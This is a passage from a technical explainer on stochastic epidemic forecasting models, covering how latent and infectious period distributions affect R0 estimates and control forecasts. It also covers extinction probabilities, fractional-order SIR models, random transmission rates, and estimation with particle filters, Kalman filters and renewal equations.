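A forecaster usually has the opposite problem, of knowing the growth rate and wanting R0. During exponential growth, the people infected a days ago were fewer than today's new infections by a factor of exp(−ra). Together, all these earlier groups must produce today's infections, so

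1 = β ∫ exp(−ra) P(a) da

where P(a) is the probability that a person is infectious a days after infection. With m latent stages and n infectious stages, and with β = R0γ, this becomes the formula that Wearing and colleagues use:

R0 = (r/γ) × (1 + r/(mσ))^m / [1 − (1 + r/(nγ))^(−n)]

With one stage of each kind, the formula reduces to the earlier one, (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ). As the number of latent stages, m, increases, the factor (1 + r/(mσ))^m approaches exp(r/σ).

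Suppose infections grow at 0.2 per day and both periods average five days, so that r/σ and r/γ are both 1. The latent period then contributes a factor of 2 if it is exponential and e, or 2.72, if it is fixed. The infectious period contributes 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2 if it is exponential and 1/(1 − 1/e) = 1.58 if it is fixed. Multiplying them gives R0:

| Latent period | Infectious period | Mean generation time | R0 | Share of transmission to prevent | Final size |
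|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Exponential | 10 days | 4.0 | 75% | 98.0% |
| Fixed | Exponential | 10 days | 5.4 | 82% | 99.6% |
| Exponential | Fixed | 7.5 days | 3.2 | 68% | 95.1% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 7.5 days | 4.3 | 77% | 98.6% |

Variation in the latent period and variation in the infectious period have opposite effects on the R0 needed to explain a given growth rate. Britton and Lindenstrand explain why with pairs of people. If one person has a latent period of one day and another of three, the first starts infecting others early, and those infections multiply while the second person is still latent. Variation in the latent period therefore speeds up an epidemic, and without it a higher R0 is needed to explain the same growth. Variation in the infectious period slows an epidemic down. Two people who are infectious for two days each have four infectious days in total, as do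 two people who are infectious for one day and three days. But the second pair has one of those days on day three, when it contributes less to growth.

*Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* expresses the same result in terms of generation times. For a given growth rate, R0 is higher if generation times are longer on average or vary less. *Anchoring the mean generation time in the SEIR to mitigate biases* suggests that modellers who are unsure of the distributions should hold the mean generation time constant. This can reduce the error but not remove it, since the first two rows of the table have the same mean generation time but R0 values of 4.0 and 5.4.

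By Wearing and colleagues' own formula, assuming exponential latent and infectious periods leads to an underestimate of R0 only when growth is fast, although they state in their summary that it always does. When both periods average five days, the exponential model gives a lower R0 than a model with fixed periods if growth is above about 0.16 per day, and a higher one if growth is slower. Leaving out the latent period leads to an underestimate more reliably. In the example, it would give an R0 of 2.0 with an exponential infectious period and 1.6 with a fixed one.

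When an epidemic grows slowly, the mean latent and infectious periods matter more than the shapes of their distributions. In Britton and Lindenstrand's SARS example, longer periods nearly doubled the estimate of R0, while changing only the shapes, with both means at 11 days, gave estimates from 2.27 to 2.51.

Estimates of R0 can differ far more when an epidemic grows fast in a small population. Wearing and colleagues fitted models to an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. An SIR model with an exponential infectious period gave an R0 of 3.74, and an SEIR model with two stages each for the latent and infectious periods gave 35.9, although the two curves looked much alike. An R0 of 35.9 is not believable for influenza, and that estimate changed a good deal with the number of data points in the fit. Making the periods more realistic does not help much if their lengths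 also have to be estimated from the same few counts.

### What the choice does to forecasts of control

The shape of the period distributions affects the final size only through the estimate of R0. This effect is small for the R0 values in the table, because an epidemic with any of them would infect at least 95% of the population. The share of transmission that control measures must prevent, 1 − 1/R0, varies more, from 68% to 82%.

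The predicted effect of isolation depends on the shape of the waiting-time distribution even when R0 is known. Suppose health workers isolate everyone three days after they become infectious. If the infectious period is always five days, this prevents 40% of transmission. If it is exponential with the same mean, isolation prevents 55%, because much of the transmission in that model comes from people who would have stayed infectious for a long time. With isolation after 30 hours, the model with two exponential periods predicts a reproduction number of 0.88 and a shrinking epidemic, while the model with two fixed periods predicts 1.08 and continued growth, even though both match the same early growth rate.

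Wearing and colleagues found the same bias in simulations of a city of one million where isolation began after a two-day delay. Exponential models generally overestimated how well isolating infectious people works. The bias can reverse for quarantine when the latent period is long compared with the quarantine and health workers isolate few infectious people. An exponential latent period then lets more infected people leave quarantine before they become infectious, so the model underestimates how well quarantine works.

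### The chance that an outbreak dies out

A single imported case often leads nowhere, and the probability of this depends on how much infectious periods vary. Take R0 = 2. With exponential periods, an infectious person's next event is an infection with probability 2/3 and recovery with probability 1/3, exactly as in Gillespie's third step. Let q be the probability that all the infections starting from one person eventually die out. If the next event is an infection, two people's chains must die out instead of one, so

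q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solution below 1 is q = 1/2. If the period is fixed, the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and all of their chains must die out:

q = exp(−2(1 − q))

This gives q = 0.203. The equation for q is the final size equation with 1 − q in place of z, so the chance of a major outbreak equals the share of people it would infect, about 80%. Erlang infectious periods give extinction probabilities in between, 38% with two stages and 30% with four. The latent period doesn't affect the extinction probability, because it delays infections without preventing any.

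Britton and Lindenstrand show that variation in the infectious period can matter as much as R0. With an R0 of 3, a single case causes a major outbreak 94% of the time if the infectious period is fixed and 67% of the time if it is exponentially distributed. Keeping the period fixed and halving R0 to 1.5 lowers the probability to 58%. The difference between fixed and exponential periods soon becomes negligible with more initial cases. With an R0 of 2 and five initial cases, the chance of extinction is 3% for exponential periods and 0.03% for fixed ones.

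These figures assume that everyone is equally infectious per day. With the superspreading that Penn and colleagues assumed for COVID-19, an outbreak that starts from one case with an R0 of 2 would die out about 63% of the time. Replacing an exponential infectious period with a more realistic one can therefore make the forecast worse if the modeller adds no other variation between people, because the exponential period at least included some.

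### Heavy tails and fractional equations

Erlang-distributed infectious periods vary less than exponential ones, but for some infections the periods vary more. If their distribution is heavy-tailed, the share of people still infected falls as a power of time, t^(−α), instead of exponentially. With α = 0.5, the share halves only when the time quadruples. *A fractional order recovery SIR model from a stochastic process* (Angstmann, Henry and McGann, 2015) cites evidence of such tails for human papillomavirus, which can cause chronic infection.

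In a continuous-time random walk model, each person moves from S to I to R and waits a random time before each move. To find how many people recover today, the model adds up everyone infected on each earlier day, weighted by the chance that an infection of that age ends today. The recovery rate therefore depends on the history of the epidemic and not just on the current value of I, unless the waiting times are exponentially distributed.

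For the infectious period, Angstmann and colleagues chose the Mittag-Leffler distribution, which has a power-law tail when α is between 0 and 1. Leaving out births, deaths and people infected before the start, the equation for infectious people becomes

dI/dt = βSI/N − μ D^(1−α) I

where μ is a constant and D^(1−α) is a fractional derivative:

D^(1−α) I(t) = (1/Γ(α)) × d/dt ∫ I(u) (t − u)^(α−1) du

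The integral runs from time 0 to t, and Γ is the gamma function. When α = 1, the expression equals I(t), and the model becomes the ordinary SIR model. The waiting times are random for each person, but the equation describes averages, so it gives a single curve and no prediction interval.

The derivation also shows which diseases such a model does not fit. If α is below 1, the mean infectious period is infinite, and people stay infected until they die. That may suit a chronic infection, but not influenza. A companion paper, *A Fractional-Order Infectivity SIR Model* (Angstmann, Henry and McGann, 2015), keeps ordinary recovery and lets infectiousness fall as a power of the time since infection. Infectiousness is then highest at the moment of infection, so the model poorly describes any disease with a latent period.

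Many other fractional models are not derived this way. Their developers simply replace the ordinary time derivatives with fractional ones. Angstmann and colleagues criticise this substitution as having no particular physical motivation beyond adding memory. The substitution also changes the units of the rates from "per day" to "per day to the power α", so a recovery rate no longer translates directly into an infectious period.

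Most of the evidence for fractional models concerns how well they fit past data. *Fractional-order SEIQRDP model for simulating the dynamics of COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) reports smaller errors than the ordinary version for every place studied. But the ordinary version is the special case in which every order equals 1, so a properly fitted fractional model can hardly do worse on the same data. In *Fractional and fractal extensions of epidemiological models* (2024), the extended versions of four kinds of model described the data better in some cases and failed in others. For COVID-19 in India, the fractional order was 0.988, very close to the ordinary model's order of 1.

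A forecast has to be tested on data that the modeller did not use for fitting. *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States* (2026) criticises earlier work for lacking such a test and runs one, in which accuracy fell as the forecast horizon grew. Because the test uses fractional equations both to reconstruct the past epidemic and to project it forward, it cannot show whether memory in the forecast itself helps. For a disease with a short infectious period, there is still little reason to prefer a fractional model to one with a few Erlang stages, whose parameters doctors and contact tracers can check.

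## What changes when transmission and recovery rates are random?

Random variation in individual infections averages out in a large epidemic, but a school holiday or a cold week changes the risk for everyone at once. Modellers represent such changes with rate noise, letting the transmission rate β and sometimes the other rates vary at random.

### Redrawing the rates every day

Besides testing how the last reported count affects a logistic curve, Faranda and colleagues built a stochastic SEIR model with rate noise. It moves forward one day at a time, and each day the computer replaces a constant rate with

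κ(t) = |κ0 + 0.2 κ0 ξ(t)|

Here κ is β, σ or γ, κ0 is its mean, and ξ(t) is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The absolute value prevents negative rates, although these would require a draw five standard deviations below the mean. The noise represents superspreading, control measures, changes in the virus and errors in detecting cases.

The mean rates were 1 per day for β, 0.27 for σ and 0.37 for γ, which gives an R0 of 2.7. Each simulated epidemic began with 2 infectious and 50,000 susceptible people. Faranda and colleagues ran the model 30 times with noise in each rate alone. Noise in σ moved the epidemic earlier or later but left the total number of infections unchanged, as the final size equation implies. Noise in β or γ changed the total by about 20%.

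That figure probably overstates the effect on infections. When the rates vary, the R0 in the final size equation becomes an average over the epidemic, weighted by the number of infectious people each day. Independent daily errors of 20% average out to about 4% over the weeks when many people are infectious, and a 4% change in an R0 of 2.7 changes the final size by only about 1%. Some of the difference may come from how the model counts infections. Faranda and Alberti (2020) published the code for a later version of the model in *Modelling the second wave of COVID-19 infections in France and Italy*. It calculates total infections by adding up the daily numbers of infectious people and multiplying by the mean recovery rate, although people in each run recover at the noisy rate. If recovery in a run is slower than average, people stay infectious for longer and the calculation overcounts them.

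Faranda and colleagues also added noise to all three rates at once. The running total of infections remained almost smooth, while the number of infectious people rose and fell irregularly, as in the case data from China, South Korea and Italy. The real data fluctuated even more than the simulations, so the researchers suggest jump noise, in which most changes are small and a few are very large. But they note that some large fluctuations came from changes in testing, which a random β should not reproduce.

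To choose the amount of noise, the paper recommends first fitting an ordinary SEIR model and measuring its typical error. For China, this error was about 2,500 people, or 20% of the peak number of infectious people, so the paper set the noise in the rates at 20%. However, a 20% error in infections is not equivalent to a 20% error in a rate, because the effect of a rate error depends on how long it lasts.

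### Why persistence matters more than size

In a model without an exposed stage, the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − γ per day while nearly everyone is susceptible. The logarithm of that number is then the logarithm of its starting value plus the sum of the daily growth rates, so any error in the logarithm is the sum of the daily errors in β.

Suppose β averages 0.4 per day with a standard deviation of 20%, or 0.08. If the errors are independent from day to day, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of time. After 50 days it is 0.08 × √50, or 0.57, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in the number of infectious people. If β is constant but the forecaster's estimate is typically off by 20%, the same error is added every day, and the standard deviation after 50 days is 0.08 × 50, or 4, which corresponds to a factor of 55.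 A constant error of only 3% would produce about as much uncertainty over 50 days as independent daily errors of 20%.

Between these two cases lie errors that last for days or weeks. For any form of rate noise, the variance of log infections after t days is the sum of the covariances between β on every pair of days:

Var[ln I(t)] = Σ Σ Cov(β(u), β(v))

The table applies this formula to five common choices. In each, β0 is 0.4 per day, s is 0.2, and ε is a standard normal draw, redrawn each day where it has the subscript t. The spread is the standard deviation of log infections, with the corresponding factor in brackets. The formulas for the random walk and mean-reverting noise are approximations for moderate noise.

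| Form of noise | Transmission rate | Spread after t days | 14 days | 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily redraw | β0(1 + sε_t) | β0 s√t | 0.30 (1.3) | 0.57 (1.8) |
| Gamma white noise | β0 G/dt, where G is a gamma draw with mean dt and variance s²dt | β0 s√t | 0.30 (1.3) | 0.57 (1.8) |
| Random walk on the log rate | ln β_t = ln β_(t−1) + ηε_t | β0 η√(t³/3) | 0.34 (1.4) | 2.3 (10) |
| Mean-reverting noise | β0 exp(x_t), where x_t = φx_(t−1) + s√(1 − φ²)ε_t | β0 s√(2τ[t − τ(1 − exp(−t/τ))]) | 0.84 (2.3) | 2.0 (7) |
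| One draw per run | β0(1 + sε) | β0 s t | 1.1 (3.1) | 4.0 (55) |

For the random walk, η is 0.028, so the log rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 after 50 days. For mean-reverting noise, φ = exp(−1/τ) with τ = 7 days, so about a third of any deviation from the mean remains after a week.

Redrawing a rate every day suits influences that are gone by the next day. The result depends on the length of the step between draws. With the same 20% noise, redrawing the rate weekly instead of daily raises the 50-day spread from 0.57 to 1.5. Gamma white noise avoids this dependence because its variance is proportional to the length of the step, so a modeller can use hourly or daily steps without changing the overall amount of noise. Gamma draws are also never negative.

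Drawing each rate once per run represents parameter uncertainty. The factor of 55 applies to a forecaster with no case data, since a few weeks of reliable counts would rule out most of the growth rates in that range. Random walks and mean-reverting noise leave the future uncertain even if the forecaster knows today's rate exactly. A random walk suits gradual changes in behaviour, because tomorrow's rate will be close to today's but next month's may not be. However, it can wander to implausible values over a long horizon because it has no normal level to return to. Mean-reverting noise suits temporary disturbances such as weather.

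The same calculation shows why a model's typical error is not enough to determine the noise. In this example, a 20% error in infections after 50 days could come from an error of about 7% that is redrawn each day or from a constant error of 1%.

An SIR model without daily noise in its rates also predicts the epidemic's peak too early, according to *Delayed epidemic peak caused by infection and recovery rate fluctuations* (Arutkin, Faranda, Alberti and Vallée, 2021). If infections rise by 20% one day and fall by 20% the next, they end up 4% below where they started, so a typical noisy epidemic grows more slowly than the average rates imply. The effect is small when growth is fast. With β at 0.4, γ at 0.2 and 20% noise in both, typical growth is only about 1.5% slower, which would delay a peak two months away by about a day. With β at 0.22, which gives an R0 of 1.1, typical growth is about 9%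 slower.

According to AIP Publishing's *Modeling Improvements Promise Increased Accuracy for Epidemic Forecasting* (2021), first-wave peaks in Italy clustered around day 55, mostly between days 42 and 80. In the second wave, when R0 was lower, the peaks centered around day 130 and varied much more. The theory predicts this pattern, but local differences in control measures and starting conditions could also have spread out the dates.

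### Second waves in France and Italy

Faranda and Alberti used daily redraws to explore what might happen after the first lockdowns in France and Italy. Their paper is dated 11 June 2020, when both countries had begun to reopen. Each French run began with one infectious person on 27 December 2019 and an average R0 of 2.68. On 17 March they cut β by 75%, because mobility data showed a drop of that size, and continued to redraw it with 20% noise. For Italy they cut it in two steps, to match the partial lockdown of 9 March and the stricter one later that month.

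Over 30 runs of the model, the first wave infected an average of 8 million people in France and 10 million in Italy. The ranges extended from a few hundred thousand to 18 million in France and 25 million in Italy. Faranda and Alberti consider the averages compatible with other estimates, but 8 million is 12% of the French population, twice the 6% estimated in the study they cite. For Italy, they cite an estimate of about 6 million, with a range of 2 to 16 million.

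These ranges are wide, but they leave out an important source of error, uncertainty about the average R0, which was the same in every run. Before the French lockdown, 80 days of independent 20% noise in all three rates would give log infections a standard deviation of about 0.49, a factor of 1.6. The published estimate of R0 that Faranda and Alberti used had a 95% interval of 2.47 to 2.86, equivalent to a standard deviation of less than 4%. If they had drawn one value from that interval for each run and kept it constant, that alone would have given log infections a standard deviation of about 0.64, a factor of 1.9.

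They then simulated three scenarios for the period after lockdown:

- With a full return to normal life, a second wave peaked in early July in both countries.
- With mobility at half its usual level, the peak came in late August and was about as high as the first. In Italy, total infections reached 40 million, with a range of 25 to 55 million.
- With strict distancing and an R0 of about 1, infections rose slowly or hardly at all, and no second wave formed.

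The three scenarios remained distinct despite the noise. Faranda and Alberti also ran the model for many values of R0 and found a sharp transition near 1.5, below which they saw no second wave. However, if 8 million of France's 67 million people were immune, infections would still grow at any R0 above about 1.14. Between 1.14 and 1.5, a second wave could still develop in the model, but slowly.

The second wave came later than in either scenario that produced one. *Mathematical modelling and projecting the second wave of COVID-19 pandemic in Europe* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a second wave in most European countries from the summer of 2020. In Italy, according to *Continuous-time stochastic processes for the spread of COVID-19 disease*, infections spread slowly for about two months from late July and then accelerated. The government imposed restrictions on 14 October and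 tightened them on 6 November. This timing is closest to Faranda and Alberti's results for an R0 between 1.5 and 2, which delayed the second wave until autumn or winter. They did not say which value of R0 was most likely, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

In a later version with the same title, Faranda and Alberti (2021) drew the rates from a log-normal distribution, which produces occasional very high values, to simulate superspreaders. They concluded that superspreaders make an epidemic less stable and harder to control. But redrawing β for the whole population represents superspreading poorly, because it changes everyone's transmission rate at once, whereas differences between individuals largely average out in a large epidemic.

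### Choosing the volatility

The volatility of a random walk, η in the table, is the typical size of its steps. If η is too small, the model cannot follow real changes in transmission and its forecasts are overconfident. If η is too large, the model follows noise in the data and its prediction intervals become too wide to be useful.

In *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules*, Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2022) used a model of COVID-19 in England in which the transmission rate β itself follows a random walk with weekly steps. They tried seven volatilities for the walk. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions and calls to a health advice line from 24 March to 31 December 2020, then forecast daily deaths for the next three weeks. The infectious period averages roughly five days, so β is about 0.2 per day when each case infects one other person. A volatility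 of 0.025 therefore corresponds to changes in β of about 12% a week.

To detect overconfidence, they used the normalised squared error score, the average of

((outcome − forecast mean) / forecast standard deviation)²

A score near 1 means that errors were about as large as the forecast implied. A higher score means the forecast was overconfident, and a lower one means it was too cautious. The evaluation also included several scores that reward accuracy, such as the ranked probability score, which is lower when the forecast puts more of its probability near the outcome.

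| Weekly volatility of β | Normalised squared error | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.9 | 697 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 182 |
| 0.0025 | 15.5 | 394 |
| 0.005 | 2.4 | 123 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 123 |
| 0.025 | 0.34 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 74 |

At 0.005, most later death counts fell outside the forecast. At 0.025, the model did best on most accuracy scores, but its intervals were too wide, with errors averaging only about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Moore and colleagues prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow because overconfidence is more likely to lead to bad decisions.

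In this model, death occurs an average of about 22 days after infection, so most people who died during the three forecast weeks had caught the disease before the forecast began. The volatility mattered largely because it determined how closely the model could follow transmission in the last weeks of December, and less because of what it allowed in January.

Moore and colleagues also replaced the full range of fitted parameter values with their averages. At a volatility of 0.025, this raised the normalised squared error from 0.34 to 17.4. Averaging removed the parameter uncertainty. It also biased the forecast, because the average of many well-fitting combinations did not itself fit well.

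The evidence for a volatility of 0.025 comes from a single three-week forecast. Moore and colleagues chose that value with the same data they used to score it, so the scores do not show how well it would perform in other periods. The results are also erratic, since 0.001 did much better than 0.0025. A forecaster would need to repeat the test over many periods, including some in which transmission changed direction.

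Forecasts also depend on how often the transmission rate can change. Alexopoulos, Birrell and De Angelis (2026) compared daily, weekly and fortnightly steps in a random walk on the log transmission rate in *A computationally efficient framework for realistic epidemic modelling*. They fitted each version to 100 days of COVID-19 data from seven English regions and forecast deaths for the following three weeks, up to mid-June 2020. In six of the seven regions, the daily version had the best interval score, which penalises wide intervals and missed outcomes. Its intervals were also usually narrower. In the Midlands they averaged 32 deaths wide, compared with 50 for weekly steps and 44 for fortnightly ones.

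The daily version was best in only four regions on the ranked probability score and the squared error of the average forecast. Unlike the others, it also linked the random walks of different regions, so the comparison with real data cannot show how much of the improvement came from daily steps. In simulations that separated the two features, changing from fortnightly to daily steps helped far more than linking the regions, but the simulated transmission rate changed every half day, which favoured short steps. Daily steps also made the fitting more than four times slower.

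### What parameter uncertainty does to the best policy

A wider forecast can change what a health service should do, even if the parameters' averages stay the same. Wu and Fu (2026) studied this in *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty*, using a simulated population of 1,000 people with one initial infection. Each run lasted ten infectious periods. They drew the contact rate and the immune share of the population once per run and kept them constant. The contact rate's standard deviation was about 32% of its mean.

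When both parameters were known, one vaccination prevented up to 1.4 or 1.5 infections, because it protected the vaccinated person and others whom that person might have infected. This maximum occurred when about 20% of people were immune and the contact rate was about 3 per infectious period. With uncertain parameters, it fell to between 0.8 and 1.2. The greatest benefit of avoiding a contact fell by roughly half, from about 0.06 infections prevented.

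Wu and Fu balanced the cost of infections against the cost of control and found that the best policy under uncertainty was to vaccinate more people, even though each vaccination brought less benefit. When the contact rate was uncertain and averaged 5, the best policy vaccinated up to 2 to 4% more of the population, or 20 to 40 extra people. When the immune share was uncertain and averaged 30%, the best contact rate was about 0.05 lower.

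The threshold for a large outbreak explains both results. If a planner knows that vaccination has brought the reproduction number below 1, another dose prevents very few infections. But when the contact rate is uncertain, a large outbreak remains possible in some runs, so extra vaccinations are worth paying for as insurance. Averaging over possible contact rates lowers the benefit of another dose where it was greatest and raises it beyond the threshold, where it was close to zero.

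Uncertainty led to stronger control at all the costs Wu and Fu plotted. The size of the change depends on the costs they chose, which make each additional vaccination more expensive as coverage approaches 100%. The direction might reverse if vaccination were so expensive that the best coverage lay far below the threshold, where uncertainty reduces the benefit of a dose.

### Does rate noise hide a wrong model?

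A model with a freely varying β can fit almost any series of case counts. If expanded testing makes reported cases rise while infections stay level, a model with constant rates may fit the counts badly, which prompts the modeller to look for the cause. A model with a random β can fit the same counts closely by raising β, but its forecast will then show infections growing when they are not. A close fit is therefore much weaker evidence for a model with random rates than for one with constant rates.

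The fitted path of the transmission rate β shows when the model's other equations fail and in which direction. Modellers can estimate this path with methods such as the particle filter, which keeps the simulated epidemics that best match the case counts. If β rises every winter, the model probably needs a seasonal term. If it falls each time the government closes schools, the model needs data on contacts. Once the modeller adds the missing cause, the remaining noise should shrink and forecasts of new data should improve. If neither happens, the explanation was probably wrong. Alexopoulos and colleagues include data on mobility, time use and school attendance from the start, so the random walk has to account only for what those data miss.

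This reply works only if the modeller examines the path of β. Even then, the modeller cannot identify the cause from the path alone, because a drop in β could reflect more cautious behaviour, warmer weather or a laboratory that has stopped sending results.

Rate noise is also a poor substitute for a cause the forecaster already knows about, because it widens the forecast without moving its centre towards the expected change. Ordinary random steps don't allow for sudden large changes either. With the volatility in the table, weekly changes in the log rate have a standard deviation of 0.075. A lockdown that cuts transmission by 75% lowers the log rate by 1.39, which is more than 18 standard deviations. If the volatility were high enough to make such a drop plausible, forecasts for ordinary weeks would be too wide to be useful. One solution is jump noise. Another is to put the lockdown into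 the model directly, as Faranda and Alberti did, and use noise for smaller, unforeseeable changes.

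## How are hidden infections and changing rates estimated from reported cases?

Forecasters have to infer the transmission rate and the true number of infections from reported cases. Most use a state-space model, which combines a model of the hidden epidemic with a model of how infections become case counts.

### The hidden epidemic and the observation model

The hidden part can be any stochastic epidemic model, such as a stochastic SIR model whose transmission rate β follows a random walk. In that example, the state is the current number of susceptible people, the number of infectious people, and the value of β. The observation model gives the probability of each possible case count for a given number of new infections. When the next state depends only on the present one, statisticians call the two models together a partially observed Markov process.

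King and colleagues used a negative binomial observation model for Ebola. If H is the number of new infections in a week, ρ is the reporting fraction and C is the number of reported cases, then C has a negative binomial distribution with

mean ρH and variance ρH + ψρ²H²

The parameter ψ sets how much the reported count varies beyond chance. If 1,000 people catch the disease and ρ is 0.2, the mean is 200 reported cases. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of 13, but setting ψ to 0.1 raises it to 65. The extra variation represents problems that affect many reports at once, such as a laboratory backlog. For large counts, the standard deviation approaches √ψ times the mean. King and colleagues estimated ψ from data up to 1 October 2014 as 0.37 for Guinea, 0.24 for Liberia and 0.038 for Sierra Leone, which correspond to standard deviations of about 60%, 50% and 20% of the mean.

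### A particle filter, step by step

A particle filter estimates the hidden state by running many simulated epidemics, called particles, alongside the real one. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, describe a basic version:

1. Simulate. The computer runs every epidemic forward to the date of the next case count, with new random draws for infections, recoveries and changes in β.
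2. Weight. Each simulation receives a weight equal to the probability of the actual count, according to the observation model.
3. Resample. The computer draws a new set of simulations from the old one, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Simulations that fit badly tend to disappear, and those that fit well are copied.
4. Repeat these steps for each later count. Copies of the same simulation soon separate, because each has its own random draws.
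5. Forecast. After the last count, the simulations simply continue without weighting. The observation model turns their infections into reported cases, and the spread of the results gives the prediction interval.

Suppose a district had 300 new infections last week, and 1,000 simulations start from there with different transmission rates. This week, 250 of them produce 200 infections, 250 produce 300, and so on, as in the table. Surveillance then reports 90 cases. With a reporting fraction of 20% and ψ at 0.1, the weights are:

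| Infections this week | Expected cases | Weight (probability of 90 cases) | Simulations before | Simulations after, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 0.03% | 250 | 11 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.58% | 250 | 186 |
| 400 | 80 | 1.24% | 250 | 398 |
| 500 | 100 | 1.26% | 250 | 405 |

Resampling raises the average number of infections from 350 to 420. It also raises the average transmission rate, because the simulations in which infections grew had higher values of β. A forecast from this point therefore starts with more infections and faster growth.

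The observation model determines how strongly a single count changes the estimate. With a Poisson distribution, which allows only for chance variation, hardly any simulations with 200 or 300 infections would remain, and the average would rise to 452. If the 90 cases included a backlog from the week before, that rise would be too large.

Particle filters have two common problems. If no simulation comes close to the reported count, all the weights are almost zero and the count does not improve the estimates. Stocks (2017), in *Iterated filtering methods for Markov process epidemic models*, treats repeated failures like this as a sign that the model may be inconsistent with the data. Second, after many rounds of copying, nearly all the simulations descend from the same few earlier ones, so they represent the early epidemic poorly. Steyn and colleagues therefore resample only the recent part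 of each history. They used 100,000 simulations to get stable estimates.

### Estimating the fixed parameters

The steps above treat fixed quantities such as ψ, the recovery rate and the volatility of β as known, but the weights can help to estimate them too. The average weight in the table, about 0.8%, estimates how probable the week's count was under the chosen parameters. Multiplying these averages over all weeks gives the likelihood. A modeller can run the filter with many sets of parameters and keep each set with a probability that depends on its likelihood and prior. Steyn and colleagues do this with 1,000 simulations per run and average the forecasts over the sets they keep, so the forecast intervals include parameter uncertainty.

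Iterated filtering searches for the single set of parameters with the highest likelihood. Each simulation has its own parameter values, which change slightly at random as the filter moves through the data. Resampling removes simulations with poor values. The filter goes through the data repeatedly, with smaller random changes each time, until the values settle. *Iterated filtering* (2011) provides mathematical theory for the approach.

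Stocks tested it on a simulated outbreak among 10,000 people, using 500 particles and 100 passes through the data. The estimates of β and γ moved towards the true values from ten random starting points, and each 95% confidence interval contained the true value. This was an easy test, since every infection was reported and the starting numbers were known.

### Kalman filters

Simulating thousands of epidemics is slow for a complicated model. A Kalman filter keeps only the mean and variance of the hidden state, along with the correlations between its parts, and corrects the mean after each count:

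new estimate = prediction + gain × (actual count − expected count)

The gain increases with the uncertainty in the prediction and decreases with the noise in the count. In the district example, the predicted number of infections has a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 112, and the expected count is 70. The gain is 2.36, so a count of 90, which is 20 more than expected, raises the estimate to 350 + 2.36 × 20, or 397. The particle filter gave 420. The results differ because the Kalman formula treats both the infections and the noise as normally distributed, and uses the same amount of noise for every possible number of infections.

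The basic formula also requires the state to change linearly, but an epidemic is nonlinear because new infections depend on S multiplied by I. The extended Kalman filter replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the current estimate. The ensemble Kalman filter instead calculates the means and variances from a set of simulations.

### Renewal equations

Many programs that estimate Rt leave out the susceptible and infectious groups and relate today's cases directly to earlier ones:

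expected cases today = Rt × Σ C(t − u) ω(u)

Here C(t − u) is the number of cases u days ago, and ω(u) is the share of secondary cases that appear u days after the case that caused them. Suppose these shares are 25%, 50% and 25% for one, two and three days. If there were 120 cases one day ago, 100 two days ago and 80 three days ago, the sum is 30 + 50 + 20 = 100. If 130 cases appear today, the estimate of Rt is 130/100 = 1.3. Most methods smooth these daily estimates, for example by letting the logarithm of Rt follow a random walk.

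A constant reporting fraction has no effect on this estimate, because it multiplies both sides of the equation, but other features of the data can change the estimate greatly. Steyn and colleagues fitted two renewal models to New Zealand's first wave of COVID-19, when many patients had caught the virus abroad. A simple model that attributed every case to local transmission estimated that Rt peaked at 6.8 on 17 March 2020. A model that separated imported cases and allowed for reporting noise estimated a peak of 1.7 on 23 March. Both fitted well, with 98% and 100% of daily counts inside their 95% intervals, so exposing the simple model's error required separate information about where people had been infected.

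Steyn and colleagues also used the New Zealand model's simulations to estimate the probability that the country had eliminated the virus. By 4 June 2020, this was 84%, the share of simulations with no new local infections over the following 28 days, assuming no more imported cases.

### Why the latest days look too low

Most people infected in the last few days have no symptoms or test result yet, so their infections are missing from case data. Reports on people who are already ill also arrive gradually, so an agency that dates cases by symptom onset has incomplete totals for the latest days and later revises them upwards.

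Suppose 200 of the people who fall ill each day will eventually be reported as cases, and reports arrive at the pace shown below. Dividing each count by the share reported so far gives an estimate of that daily total, and the last column shows the estimate's typical error from chance alone.

| Days since symptoms began | Share reported so far | Count shown today | Typical error after correction |
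|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40 | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 7% |
| 2 | 75% | 150 | 4% |
| 3 | 90% | 180 | 2% |
| 4 | 100% | 200 | None |

The uncorrected counts make a steady epidemic appear to collapse. Dividing each count by the share reported so far, the simplest form of nowcasting, restores it to 200. This works only if reports arrive at their usual pace. If a public holiday halves the share that arrives on the same day, the corrected figure for today is 100 instead of 200.

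The observation model can include delays directly. In Steyn and colleagues' model of COVID-19 in New Zealand in 2024, the expected number of cases on a given day is the sum of infections on earlier days, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding delay. The average delay is 5.5 days. One version also includes a reporting rate for each day of the week. When they left out the weekday pattern, that variation was counted as random noise. The estimate of ψ rose from 0.011 to 0.073, and the ranked probability score four weeks ahead was about 1.5 times as high. Even with the weekday pattern, every later count fell inside the 95% intervals, which suggests that the intervals were too wide. Steyn and colleagues suspect that the random walk for Rt is partly to blame.

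### Two estimators compared on influenza

Delays make the newest values of Rt the hardest to estimate, because the infections they describe have hardly begun to appear in the data. Estimates for the last few days therefore depend largely on the method's assumptions about how Rt changes. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) compares two methods on US hospital admissions for influenza. EpiNow2 is a Bayesian program that the CDC uses for its published influenza estimates. ConvRt, the paper's own method, reconstructs daily infections from the counts and then fits a smooth curve for Rt. It penalises changes in Rt more heavily towards the end of the curve, where there is less information.

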